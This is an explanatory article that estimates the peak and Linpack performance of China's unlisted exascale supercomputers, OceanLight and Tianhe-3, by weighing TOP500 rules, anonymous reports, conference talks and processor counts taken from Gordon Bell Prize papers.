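# Inferring China's unlisted exascale supercomputers from scientific publications

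## Supercomputers, the TOP500 and China's missing machines

A supercomputer is made up of thousands of smaller computers that work together on a single problem, such as forecasting the weather or simulating a nuclear weapon. The TOP500, a public ranking, has listed the fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. From 2021 China ran at least one supercomputer, and by many accounts two, fast enough to rank at or near the top, but it entered neither. The first is OceanLight, the successor to Sunway TaihuLight. The second, which most writers call Tianhe-3, is the successor to Tianhe-2, and much less about it is certain. Nearly everything outsiders know about the two machines comes from scientists who ran programs on them and published the results, from conference talks, and from anonymous sources.

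Estimating a machine's size from scientific papers is mostly arithmetic. The hard part is knowing which kind of speed an author means, because different measures of the same machine's speed can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Peak speed, measured speed and precision

A supercomputer consists of nodes joined by a network. Each node has its own memory and one or more processors. A processor contains cores, each of which runs its own stream of instructions, and a large machine has millions of cores. Many nodes also have accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once.

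Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop/s is 10^18. An exascale machine can perform at least one exaflop/s in double precision, though writers differ over whether it must reach that speed in a test or whether a theoretical peak that high is enough.

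The figure on paper is the peak performance: the number of processors times the most that each can do. TaihuLight, in the Chinese city of Wuxi, makes an easy example. In the June 2026 edition of the TOP500, Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) list it with 10,649,600 cores, in processors of 260 cores that run at 1.45 gigahertz, or 1.45 billion clock cycles a second. That makes 40,960 processors. Each can complete 2,112 double-precision operations in a cycle, a little over eight per core, and so:

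40,960 processors × 2,112 operations per cycle × 1.45 billion cycles per second = 125.4 petaflop/s

This matches the peak in the list. An outsider who knows the processor's design can also divide the peak to get the number of processors, or use the number of processors to work out an unpublished peak.

Real programs run slower than that, because processors spend time waiting for data. Alan Laub, who first headed a computing programme at the US Department of Energy, called peak performance "the manufacturer's guarantee that you can't compute faster than that", a line that the organisers of the field's main American conference quoted in SC16 (2016). Sustained performance is the rate that somebody measures while a program or a benchmark runs. The benchmark behind the TOP500 is Linpack (HPL), which solves a very large set of linear equations in double precision, and it flatters most machines.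 TaihuLight reached 93.0 petaflop/s on it, 74% of its peak. Across the five machines that reach an exaflop/s on Linpack, the share runs from 51% to 82%, on the figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). All speeds here are in exaflop/s:

| Machine | Country | Peak (double precision) | Linpack (double precision) | Linpack as share of peak | Mixed-precision benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.736 | 2.198 | 80% | 7.92 |
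| El Capitan | United States | 2.821 | 1.809 | 64% | 16.7 |
| Frontier | United States | 2.056 | 1.353 | 66% | 11.4 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.980 | 1.012 | 51% | 11.6 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.226 | 1.000 | 82% | 7.92 |

So an outsider who has worked out only that a machine's peak is 1.5 exaflop/s should expect a Linpack result between about 0.77 and 1.22 exaflop/s, which could be above or below the exascale threshold. Scientific programs can run far slower than Linpack. El Capitan reached 17.4 petaflop/s, well under 1% of its peak, on HPCG, a benchmark that resembles many of these programs more closely. A low speed reported in a research paper is therefore not evidence that the machine has a low peak.

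Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number: 64 in double precision (FP64), 32 in single (FP32) and 16 in half (FP16). Using fewer bits increases rounding errors but lets a processor do more calculations per second. Many scientific simulations need 64 bits, while AI models can be trained with 16 or fewer. HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark in the table, lets a machine do much of the work at lower precision and still reach an answer with double-precision accuracy. CHIE-4, a cluster of Nvidia GPUs that belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank, sustains 0.135 exaflop/s on Linpack and 3.3 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, 24 times as much. SoftBank could truthfully say that CHIE-4 runs at more than three exaflop/s, even though it falls far short of exascale in the usual sense. Readers of a paper about an unlisted machine therefore need to establish the precision before they can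 interpret the reported speed.

### How a machine gets onto the TOP500

The TOP500 began as a one-off exercise for a small conference in Mannheim in 1993. Its compilers made a second list later that year, found the comparison useful, and have published a new list every June and November since, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

TOP500's rules fix the method of solving the equations, so a problem with n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations on any machine. The score is the number of operations divided by the running time. TaihuLight's entry used n = 12,288,000, which comes to 1.24 × 10^21 operations, so at 93.0 petaflop/s the run must have taken about 3.7 hours. To keep scores comparable between machines, entrants may not use algorithms that need fewer operations, compute in lower precision and refine the answer afterwards, or imitate floating-point arithmetic with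 integers.

Submitters fill in a short entry giving the manufacturer, system, site, year of installation, field of use, processors, memory and Linpack result. The organisers check a random sample of entries by contacting the sites. They can remove a system without giving a reason, and they exclude machines assembled only to run Linpack.

These checks apply only to submitted entries, and submission is voluntary. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, noted that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois boycott the ranking, even if they run Linpack while breaking in a new machine. Much of the world's newest hardware is also missing because it has gone into AI data centres instead of traditional supercomputers, as the Chinese journalist 翁 (2026) observed in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

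A machine can therefore exist, and even have an unpublished Linpack score, without appearing on the list. An entry is much more informative, since it gives the core count, the peak and measured speeds, and often the power consumption.

### What a Gordon Bell entry discloses

Scientists have their own reason to publish performance figures, the Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards each year for achievement in high-performance computing. Bell, a pioneer of parallel machines who died in 2024, funded the $10,000 award. Unlike the TOP500, which ranks systems, the prize goes to the people who get the most science out of them, according to the SC16 conference.

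A team enters by submitting a paper that must follow a set plan. The 2013 rules, in SC13's *ACM Gordon Bell Prize*, gave authors up to a page to describe the system they measured on and up to two more for the results: how performance changed as they used more of the machine, how long the problem took to solve, how efficiently the program used memory and network, and the peak speed it reached. The ACM's 2016 rules, reprinted in HPCwire (2016), added that the committee picks finalists on measured performance and disregards extrapolations. Nominators had to be ready to reproduce their numbers, and the finalists' papers went into the conference proceedings, where rivals could scrutinize them.

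Neither set of rules mentions precision, but authors have good reason to state it because readers can't compare speeds without it. For instance, a team that ran a materials-science program on the American supercomputer Summit reported 105.9 petaflop/s in double precision on 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs, or 52.7% of the machine's peak, in an abstract quoted by Berkeley Lab. Those figures put Summit's peak at about 201 petaflop/s, or about 7.3 teraflop/s per GPU (a teraflop/s is 10^12 floating-point operations per second). The same calculation works for a machine whose owner has never listed it.

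A paper covers only the part of the machine that its authors used. The Summit team wrote that it had the entire system. When authors don't state how much of the machine they used, the number of processors in their largest run is only a minimum for the whole machine.

In 2021 the ACM gave its prize to work on OceanLight, a machine that the TOP500 did not list. A team of 14 had used it to repeat a calculation that Google had run in 200 seconds on its quantum computer, Sycamore. Google had claimed that the fastest supercomputer would need more than 10,000 years, but the team did it in about 300 seconds, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Sunway exascale supercomputer team wins top prize*.

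### China's record on the list

A few years earlier, China's largest supercomputers appeared openly on the TOP500. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, took first place in June 2013 and kept it until TaihuLight displaced it in June 2016. By that November, China and the United States were "pacing each other", according to CDRinfo's *China Dominates Global Supercomputers List* (2016). TaihuLight last led the list in November 2017, and Summit overtook it the following June.

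Chinese owners did not submit a flagship system to retake the lead. Tom's Hardware dates the end of flagship submissions to around 2021, after the US government had put Sunway's centre in Wuxi and the manufacturer Sugon on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American technology to the foreign organisations on that list. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) implies that the break came in 2023, because it describes China's reappearance in 2026 as a return after three years. Both dates can be right if Chinese owners kept submitting smaller systems for a while after they stopped submitting the largest.

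China returned to the top of the list in June 2026, when LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered at No. 1. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 did not follow it. The top 39 systems on the June list, all with Linpack scores of at least 69.1 petaflop/s, include only two from mainland China: LineShine and, at No. 27, the ten-year-old TaihuLight. The top ten did not change in November. The fastest newcomer was a South Korean system at 342.6 petaflop/s, and TOP500 (2026) noted that "No other big system from China was reported". A machine listed with an exascale Linpack score would rank in the first handful of places under any name, and LineShine is the only Chinese machine there.

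China has 18 systems on the November list, which puts it seventh among countries and regions, against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). In June it had 30, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Only 27 systems were new in November, so only 27 dropped off. At least one of the new systems was Chinese, a cloud system run by China Telecom, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). If both counts are right, at least 13 of the 27 departures were Chinese. These were probably old machines near the bottom of the list that fell below the entry threshold as it rose from 2.66 to 2.86 petaflop/s. Their owners had probably submitted nothing to replace them, so the list has become a poor guide to Chinese supercomputers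 of every size.

When LineShine first appeared, TOP500 described it as "a previously unlisted system", and "unlisted" also fits OceanLight and Tianhe-3. An unlisted machine is absent from a voluntary ranking, which breaks no rule. It is not necessarily secret, as OceanLight's users published papers about it under their own names and won a prize. "Undeclared" is a more serious term from arms control. A state that has signed a nuclear safeguards agreement must declare its nuclear material to inspectors, and any material it leaves out is undeclared, in breach of the agreement. The term does not currently apply to supercomputers because no treaty or other agreement obliges a state to declare them.

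## What unnamed sources and conference talks reported

People who know an unpublished Linpack score can still disclose it. A few people spoke about OceanLight and Tianhe-3 to journalists or a conference audience, but they published no data that others could check. How reliable their accounts are depends on how they could have known and on whether the people who agree with them learned it independently.

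When the June 2021 TOP500 appeared without a new Chinese flagship, Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee who co-founded the ranking, spoke of "rumors that they have at least one exascale machine", according to insideHPC's *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List* (2021). He guessed that China was holding back. In *HPC*, the slides for a keynote that September, Dongarra (2021) summed up the exascale race as "China says 2021" but did not name a machine.

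### The October 2021 report

On 26 October The Next Platform (2021) reported that two Chinese machines had passed an exaflop/s on Linpack. It relied on an anonymous source, described only as living in the United States and knowing about events in China. According to this person, OceanLight sustained 1.05 exaflop/s in Linpack runs in March 2021, against a peak of 1.3 exaflop/s, and drew 35 megawatts. The source said that Tianhe-3 had an almost identical peak and also reached exascale on Linpack that March, but did not give its exact score or power consumption. The same person described a programme called Futures, which aimed to build a 20-exaflop/s machine by 2025.

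The article also gave figures of 42 million cores and 4.4 exaflop/s in mixed precision, which came from a preview of the Gordon Bell paper on OceanLight, not from the source. They are good evidence that a very large machine existed, but they don't corroborate the Linpack score printed beside them.

In November The Next Platform explained that it first heard of the results in April 2021, off the record, from a contact at a Chinese facility well known to followers of the TOP500. The contact was unhappy that so much engineering work would go unrecognised abroad. The Next Platform then spent several months gathering enough information to publish. The story therefore had at least two sources, but The Next Platform did not name the contact's facility, and someone who worked on one of the machines might have known about the other only from colleagues. It also did not explain how the American source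 had learned the figures, so both accounts could have come from the same few engineers.

The Next Platform also suspected that China had leaked the results on purpose. A deliberate leak can be accurate, but the leaker chooses which numbers to release.

Other outlets soon repeated the story, but they all relied on one report, from The Next Platform. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, credited it and added no source of its own, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier* relied on the same article. Futurism advised readers to take the claim "with a grain of salt". Almost a year later, VOA's *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) still cited The Next Platform for OceanLight's peak.

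An anonymous comment under an earlier article in The Next Platform is weak evidence of another informant. The commenter wrote that a Sunway machine in the coastal city of Qingdao had been running since March, with a Linpack score of about 1.05 exaflop/s, and expected Tianhe-3 to be fully running within months. The comment is undated, so the commenter may have taken the score from the October report, but that report did not mention Qingdao or an unfinished Tianhe-3.

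### Kahaner's talk at SC21

In November 2021 David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program (ATIP), spoke about Chinese supercomputers at the SC21 conference. He gave the already published figures for OceanLight, 1.3 exaflop/s peak and 1.05 on Linpack, and higher ones for Tianhe-3, 1.7 peak and 1.3 on Linpack. According to Data Center Dynamics, he said he had been told of the Tianhe-3 result only "the day before yesterday" and that it came from the first Linpack run.

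Data Center Dynamics explained the difference by saying that the builders had completed Tianhe-3 only at the end of October, so the earlier report described an unfinished system. If so, about three quarters of the machine was in place in March. This is possible, but only if "first" means the first run on the complete machine. Alternatively, someone may have confused Tianhe-3's peak with its Linpack score, since 1.3 exaflop/s is the peak in the October report and the Linpack score in Kahaner's talk.

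Kahaner's evidence is therefore stronger for Tianhe-3 than for OceanLight. His Tianhe-3 figures differed from the published ones and had reached him that week, so he had his own informant, even if he was passing on hearsay. His OceanLight figures may have come from the same informant, or he may have repeated the October report. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers*, which drew on slides that an audience member had posted on Twitter, described the 1.05 exaflop/s as an ATIP estimate.

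HPCwire, another trade publication, said that multiple sources had corroborated the core of the talk. It did not name them, and they could include the people who had spoken to The Next Platform. HPCwire also reported that two Chinese systems had been provisionally entered for the TOP500 in 2019, at about 260 and 315 petaflop/s, and withdrawn before publication. Either would have taken first place from Summit, which ran at 148.6 petaflop/s. The ranking's organisers could confirm or deny this report, unlike most of the testimony. In November 2021, they noted reports of several Chinese exascale systems but added only that no results had been submitted for them.

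### The delayed third system

Kahaner also described a third exascale machine, which the manufacturer Sugon was to build for the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. It was due in 2022 with a speed of two exaflop/s, but he expected a delay because of its processors.

China had built three exascale prototypes by 2018, from the Sunway team, the Tianhe team and Sugon. Sugon's used processors from Hygon, a Chinese company that made a version of AMD's x86 design under licence. In October 2018, TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype* warned that Washington could cut off such licences, which would "effectively scuttle" plans for Chinese x86 supercomputers. In June 2019 the US government added Sugon and Hygon to its Entity List.

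Sugon had a fallback. Earlier in 2021 Depei Qian of Beihang University, a regular speaker on China's exascale programme, had said that Sugon would use a new version of the Hygon processor with a Hygon accelerator. Kahaner thought Sugon was unlikely to make the change soon. The American computer scientist David Bader told VOA in 2022 that Sugon was already using Hygon processors and accelerators in place of Intel's and Nvidia's. His statement suggests that the parts existed, but it doesn't show that anyone had built an exascale machine from them.

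There is no sign that Sugon ever finished the system. The Shenzhen centre's exascale machine is instead LineShine. Dongarra writes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) that the centre designed and built it with a company called Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center and other partners, starting on the hardware in 2023. Its LX2 processors use the Arm architecture rather than x86, and Dongarra mentions neither Sugon nor Hygon. Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026) credits the design to a team under Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University. Shenzhen most likely gave up on Sugon's machine and started again with a different processor, but this is an inference from the place and the dates, since neither account describes LineShine as a replacement.

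### Dongarra and the count of three

Dongarra was more cautious than the many later articles that say, usually on his authority, that China has "at least three" exascale supercomputers. In June 2022 he told the South China Morning Post that the organisers had received no benchmark runs from OceanLight or Tianhe-3, so "their performance remains a mystery" (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*). In September 2023, after a workshop in Beijing, he told the same newspaper that three machines might already be running (Ling, *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*).

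The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*, a summary of the interview, lists the three as OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and Sugon's system for Shenzhen. These are the successors to the three 2018 prototypes. If Dongarra meant these machines, he probably counted one too many. The evidence better supports a count of two for 2023, because Shenzhen was only beginning work on LineShine's hardware that year.

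Dongarra said that the field had a general idea of the machines from research papers about the science done on them. His account therefore rests partly on papers that anyone can read, although he also talks to Chinese colleagues. In the same interview he said of the Chinese, "They have not run the benchmarks", which contradicts both The Next Platform and Kahaner. A year later he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*, "The Chinese have machines that are faster," and "They just have not submitted the results." The later statement allows for unpublished runs, but in neither did he say that he had seen a score. He was comparing the machines with Frontier, which had entered the TOP500 at 1.102 exaflop/s. On Kahaner's figures, Tianhe-3 would have beaten that and OceanLight would not.

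Journalists then repeated these claims without the earlier caution. Notebookcheck's *China's updated supercomputer list shows minimal gains*, from December 2024, credited Dongarra with the claim of at least three machines. It gave their speeds as 1.3 to 1.7 exaflop/s and mentioned talk of a two-exaflop/s machine with Hygon processors. All of these figures had appeared in Kahaner's talk three years earlier. The Hygon machine appears to be the delayed Shenzhen system, which was by then described as if it might exist. A month later, insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) stated that China "is thought to have at least three in operation today". Asia Times counted TaihuLight as an exascale machine, although its speed is 93 petaflop/s.

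A newer set of speeds also circulates. In February 2024 The Next Platform repeated figures from its own November 2023 article: 2.05 exaflop/s peak and 1.57 on Linpack for Tianhe-3, which it called rumoured, and 1.5 and 1.22 for OceanLight. The table sets them beside the older figures, all in exaflop/s and double precision:

| Report | OceanLight: peak / Linpack | Tianhe-3: peak / Linpack | Stated basis |
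|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Platform, October 2021 | 1.3 / 1.05 | 1.3 / "exascale" | Anonymous source in the United States |
| Kahaner, November 2021 | 1.3 / 1.05 | 1.7 / 1.3 | Unnamed informants |
| The Next Platform, February 2024 | 1.5 / 1.22 | 2.05 / 1.57 | Rumour for Tianhe-3, none given for OceanLight |

The new Linpack scores are almost the same share of peak as the old ones, 81% for OceanLight and 76 to 77% for Tianhe-3. A machine enlarged without a design change could keep roughly the same share, but someone could also have calculated the new scores by applying the old percentages to revised peaks, without running the benchmark again. The Next Platform also sketched a Tianhe-3 with 160,000 processors that would reach 2.06 exaflop/s at peak. It chose that processor count to match the rumour, so the sketch shows that such a machine is conceivable but doesn't confirm its size.

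### The doubts of 2021

After SC21, Tom's Hardware argued that the Linpack scores might be wrong, mainly because OceanLight's score of 1.05 exaflop/s in double precision seemed too high. The prize-winning simulation on the same machine ran at 1.2 exaflop/s in single precision, and processors often work twice as fast in single precision as in double.

This objection has not held up. As a reader pointed out under the article, real programs rarely get as close to peak speed as Linpack does, so both results can be true. The processor may also run no faster in single precision than in double. Lockwood's *New Sunway*, a compilation of published details, lists the single-precision speed of an OceanLight node as both 27.6 teraflop/s, about twice the double-precision speed, and 14.03 teraflop/s, exactly the same as the double-precision speed. If the lower figure is right, 1.2 exaflop/s in single precision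 is about what one would expect from a machine that scored 1.05 exaflop/s on Linpack.

Tom's Hardware also accused the team of rigging the simulation by lowering its precision. Gordon Bell entrants may use mixed precision, and this team reported it openly. Dmitry Liakh of Oak Ridge National Laboratory made a more serious criticism. He had worked on the simulations of Google's quantum computer that the Chinese team set out to beat, and he told The Next Platform that the team had sampled the space of only 21 quantum bits instead of all 53. He said a rigorous simulation would take days. If he was right, the headline comparison with Google was unfair. But he did not dispute the speed or the 41.9 million cores, and The Next Platform continued to call OceanLight a true exascale machine.

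The third doubt was whether China could build an exascale machine with acceptable power consumption. It has since done so with LineShine, which drew 40 to 42 megawatts during its Linpack run. But that run was in 2026 and used a different processor, so it is weak evidence of what Sunway's engineers could do in 2021.

Design & Reuse, an electronics site, pointed out that 1.2 exaflop/s in single precision does not prove that a machine is exascale in the usual sense. Confidence has grown since then, mostly because more papers appeared. When Chinese researchers published another simulation on some 40 million Sunway cores in April 2022, Steve Conway of the analyst firm Hyperion Research said that it added credibility to the idea of unreported exascale Linpack results, according to insideHPC's *Exascale in China?* (2022). Tom's Hardware had changed its tone by 2026, when its article *China tops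 the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* described OceanLight and Tianhe-3 as machines that the community had "long believed" in. The papers justify that belief in OceanLight's existence and great size, but they do not provide a second source for its Linpack score.

### Checking what only the informants supplied

Outsiders can work out OceanLight's peak performance from its research papers, but they depend on testimony for its Linpack score, its power consumption, the date of the runs and, to a large extent, its location.

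The Linpack score is plausible. A reader of The Next Platform asked whether 81% of peak was too high. TaihuLight managed only 74%, but the Japanese machine Fugaku reaches 82% and LineShine 80%. A closer comparison is the unnamed machine in first place on China's own Top 100 list, which reached 79%. Notebookcheck reports that it has 15,974,400 cores and a Linpack score of 487.94 petaflop/s, and insideHPC gives its peak as 620 petaflop/s. It is very probably a Sunway machine with OceanLight's processor or a close relative, because the core count equals exactly 40,960 processors of 390 cores each. OceanLight's processor has 390 cores, and TaihuLight has 40,960 processors. (insideHPC gives 160,000 processors, but the cores do not divide evenly among that many.)

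If OceanLight's peak was 1.3 exaflop/s, as reported, it needed to achieve at least 77% of that to reach an exaflop/s on Linpack. At TaihuLight's 74%, it would have fallen just short. If the peak was 1.5 exaflop/s, 67% would have been enough.

The 35-megawatt figure is more doubtful, and no second source has reported OceanLight's power consumption. Together with 1.05 exaflop/s, it implies an efficiency of 30.0 gigaflop/s per watt (a gigaflop/s is 10^9 floating-point operations per second). TaihuLight achieved about six. The most efficient machine on the June 2021 Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, reached 29.7, but it was a small Japanese system ranked 337th on the TOP500. OceanLight would have beaten it at a far larger scale. The implied efficiency also matches China's official goal of at least 30 gigaflop/s per watt for its exascale systems, which Qian gave in a 2018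 talk, as TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* reported. The engineers may have hit their target exactly, but the source may equally have reported a design goal as a measurement. Such a large gain may have been within reach of Chinese designers, since developers of a processor for the Tianhe line reported 45.4 gigaflop/s per watt in 2022, though for the chip alone.

The prize paper confirms that OceanLight was working by the autumn of 2021, but not that anyone ran Linpack on it in March. The October source's one prediction was a 20-exaflop/s machine by 2025. None had appeared publicly by then, and LineShine's peak is only about 11 exaflop/s even in half precision. Plans slip, however, so the source could have been wrong about this one and still right about a test that had already taken place.

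The sources disagree most about where the machines are. The Next Platform placed OceanLight in Wuxi, its anonymous commenter said Qingdao, and Lockwood lists Qingdao with a "maybe". FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500*, summarising HPCwire's account of Kahaner's talk, placed Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, while Tom's Hardware, working from his slides, placed it in Guangzhou. The Next Platform first said Tianjin and later said Guangzhou, because it assumed that Tianhe-3 is the same machine as Tianhe Xingyi, which was unveiled in Guangzhou in December 2023. Several of its readers objected that they are two different computers.

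## Working out OceanLight's size from its research papers

Nobody can check the speeds that the informants reported for OceanLight, but the scientists who ran programs on it published how many processors they used and how fast each one can run. Readers can multiply the two to get a peak speed.

### The prize-winning run

*Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that simulates a quantum computer on an ordinary one and won that year's Gordon Bell Prize. Quantum computers store information in qubits, and an exact description of n entangled qubits can take 2^n numbers. For 49 qubits, that requires 8 petabytes of memory in double precision. To avoid storing the whole description, the team turned the quantum circuit into a network of tensors (tables of numbers with many dimensions) and cut the network into slices small enough to fit in memory. For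 their main circuit, each output value took 32^6 slices, or about 1.07 billion. Processors can work through the slices independently and then add up the results, so the method is well suited to a machine with a hundred thousand processors.

The team simulated several circuits, and OceanLight's well-known time and speeds come from different ones. The speeds come from a test circuit of 100 qubits in a ten-by-ten grid, on which the program sustained 1.2 exaflop/s in single precision and 4.4 exaflop/s in a mixture of single and half precision. The time comes from the 53-qubit circuit that Google had run on Sycamore. OceanLight finished that simulation in 304 seconds, running at only 102 petaflop/s in mixed precision, and reached 60.4 petaflop/s in single precision.

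The speeds differ so much because of the time spent fetching data from memory. The ten-by-ten circuit breaks down into multiplications between tensors of similar size, so a processor does a lot of arithmetic on every number it fetches. Sycamore's circuit leads to multiplications of a very large tensor by a very small one, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. Taking the single-precision speed of the Sycamore run as the machine's peak would underestimate the peak by a factor of about 25.

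### From processors to peak speed

Most writers call OceanLight's processor the SW26010-Pro, though Liu and colleagues write SW26010P. It is a Chinese design, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures it with 14-nanometre technology, which was no longer advanced, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*. The processor has six core groups. Each group consists of one management core, 64 computing cores in an eight-by-eight grid, and a connection to 16 gigabytes of memory. That makes 65 cores per group and 390 per processor. Each node has one processor, so a count of nodes is also a count of processors. The largest run used 107,520 of them:

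107,520 processors × 390 cores = 41,932,800 cores

This is exactly the core count that Liu and colleagues reported. They gave the peak speed for a pair of core groups instead of a whole processor, because one slice of their calculation needed more than 16 gigabytes and they had to spread it over two groups. A pair can reach 4.7 teraflop/s, and a processor has three pairs:

4.7 teraflop/s × 3 pairs × 107,520 processors = 1.52 exaflop/s

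The authors' own table rounds this to 1.5 exaflop/s, which makes the 1.2 exaflop/s that they measured 80% of the peak.

These figures are for single precision, however. If the processor ran half as fast in double precision, the machine's peak would be 0.76 exaflop/s, below exascale.

Other sources settle the question. The Next Platform, drawing on a 2022 paper about training an AI model on OceanLight, gives the processor's peak as 14.03 teraflop/s in both double and single precision, and 55.3 teraflop/s in half precision. The processor's design leads to almost the same number. TaihuLight's processor completes 2,112 operations per cycle, which is what one gets from 256 computing cores at eight operations each and four management cores at 16. OceanLight's computing cores handle 512 bits at a time, or eight double-precision numbers, twice as many as TaihuLight's. Each should therefore complete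 16 operations per cycle, a multiplication and an addition on each of the eight numbers. The Next Platform reported in 2023 that these cores run at 2.25 gigahertz. Six groups of 64 make 384 computing cores, so:

384 cores × 16 operations per cycle × 2.25 billion cycles per second = 13.824 teraflop/s

*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives exactly this figure for the double-precision peak. The six management cores, which run at 2.1 gigahertz, would add about 0.2 teraflop/s if they still complete 16 operations per cycle, bringing the total to 14.03 teraflop/s. The two published ratings probably differ only because some authors count the management cores and others don't. For 107,520 processors, these ratings give double-precision peaks of 1.49 and 1.51 exaflop/s.

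*TensorMD* (2023), on a program that simulates the motion of atoms, describes a processor called the SW39000 in the successor to TaihuLight. The SW39000 has six core groups, 390 cores, 512-bit arithmetic and the same memory as the SW26010-Pro, so it is almost certainly the same chip under another name. But the paper gives a lower clock speed for the computing cores, 2.15 gigahertz, which would reduce the peak to 13.2 teraflop/s per processor and 1.42 exaflop/s for 107,520 processors, still well above one exaflop/s. The operators may have run the machine more slowly at times, or the number may be a mistake.

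### Why the result is a minimum

The 107,520 processors are only a minimum for the whole machine, because authors choose the size of a run for many reasons, some unrelated to the size of the computer.

A paper's largest run may not use the whole machine. In *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System*, first posted in August 2021 and later revised, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) used at most 490,000 core groups, or 31,850,000 cores. That isn't a whole number of processors. They chose 490,000, which is 700 × 700, because one step of their program arranges its processes in a square grid. Their smaller tests also used square numbers: 4,900, 10,000, 40,000 and 90,000. They thought the program would scale easily to the whole machine, which means the machine was larger than their largest run. From this paper and the processor's rating alone, a reader could have calculated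 a minimum of 1.13 exaflop/s.

The prize paper's minimum of about 1.5 exaflop/s is roughly a sixth higher than the peak of 1.3 exaflop/s that the informants gave for March 2021. A peak of 1.3 exaflop/s corresponds to about 94,000 processors at full speed, or 107,520 processors at just under 2 gigahertz. The engineers may have tested an unfinished machine that spring or run it below full speed as a precaution, or the informants may have passed on an old design target. The papers don't show which explanation is right. But the evidence for an exascale peak doesn't depend on the informants, because the published figures exceed theirs.

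There is some evidence that the team did not exaggerate its speed. They counted the arithmetic operations in two ways, from the program's instructions and from counters built into the processors. The counters gave a result 10 to 20% higher, and the team used the lower one. They timed each case three times and reported the average. The speed is also consistent with their processor count. On the program's most favourable calculations, a pair of core groups reached about 4.4 teraflop/s. At that rate, reaching 1.2 exaflop/s takes at least 91,000 processors, and a real run would need more because it always loses some speed to coordination. All these numbers come from the same team, so checking them against each other would probably expose a careless fraud but would not expose a careful one.

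### What the criticism leaves standing

In an appendix to a version of the prize paper dated 23 November 2021, Liu and colleagues largely concede Dmitry Liakh's criticism that they sampled only 21 of Sycamore's 53 qubits. Google's machine had produced a million samples, but because of noise only about 0.2% of them, or 2,000, counted as valid. A fair simulation would produce 2,000 perfect samples. The team instead fixed the values of 32 qubits and calculated all 2^21 outcomes (about two million) for the remaining 21. These outcomes share most of their arithmetic, so calculating them all takes hardly more computation than calculating one, but they are not independent samples.

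The paper's headline claim to have nearly matched Google's 200 seconds is weak. Its appendix multiplies 304 seconds by 2,000 to get about seven days, which it calls a naive comparison. The paper cites newer methods that should reduce the time, and says that finding the fairest comparison was "not our main focus". Liakh estimated that an exascale machine would take one or two days.

None of this affects the estimate of OceanLight's size. The disputed shortcut was used in the Sycamore run, while the speeds of 1.2 and 4.4 exaflop/s come from the ten-by-ten circuit, and the processor count doesn't depend on what the program was doing. The Next Platform was scathing about the award and called the application "really just a benchmark", but it also concluded that China had used the paper to confirm that the machine was real.

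Like the prize team, the later teams discussed here did not measure an exaflop/s in double precision. In *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows*, Fu, Shen and colleagues (2023) simulated the flow of hot gas past turbine blades entirely in double precision. They sustained 115.8 petaflop/s on 350,000 core groups, or about 58,300 processors, which is 14% of those processors' peak.

A result that low is normal for this kind of program, and OceanLight's memory makes it worse. Each processor can fetch 307.2 gigabytes of data per second for its 13.8 teraflop/s. *PWDFT-SW* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives 136 gigabytes per second for TaihuLight's processors, which had a peak of 3.06 teraflop/s, so the new processor gets data half as fast relative to its speed. Research papers alone thus establish that OceanLight is exascale by its peak, but evidence of a measured exaflop/s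 in double precision has to come from the unpublished Linpack result.

### The 160-cabinet estimate

A minimum doesn't show how much larger a machine might be, and The Next Platform tried several times to guess. In February 2021, before any of these papers appeared, it supposed that Sunway's engineers would keep TaihuLight's clock speed, double the number of cores and the width of their arithmetic, and double the cabinets to 80. That machine would barely have reached a peak of one exaflop/s. The real design has only 50% more computing cores per processor, a much faster clock and more cabinets. Three of the six finalist papers for the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize gave details of the real design, but The Next Platform did not notice them until March 2022.

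In its March article, The Next Platform converted the processor count, 107,520, into cabinets. *PEPS++* (2018), a paper about an earlier physics program, describes TaihuLight as having 40 cabinets with 1,024 processors each. The Next Platform believed that the new processor fits the old sockets, and assumed that OceanLight's cabinets also hold 1,024 processors. Dividing 107,520 by 1,024 gives exactly 105 cabinets. The whole number mildly supports the assumption, since a team that filled complete cabinets of that size would use a multiple of 1,024 processors.

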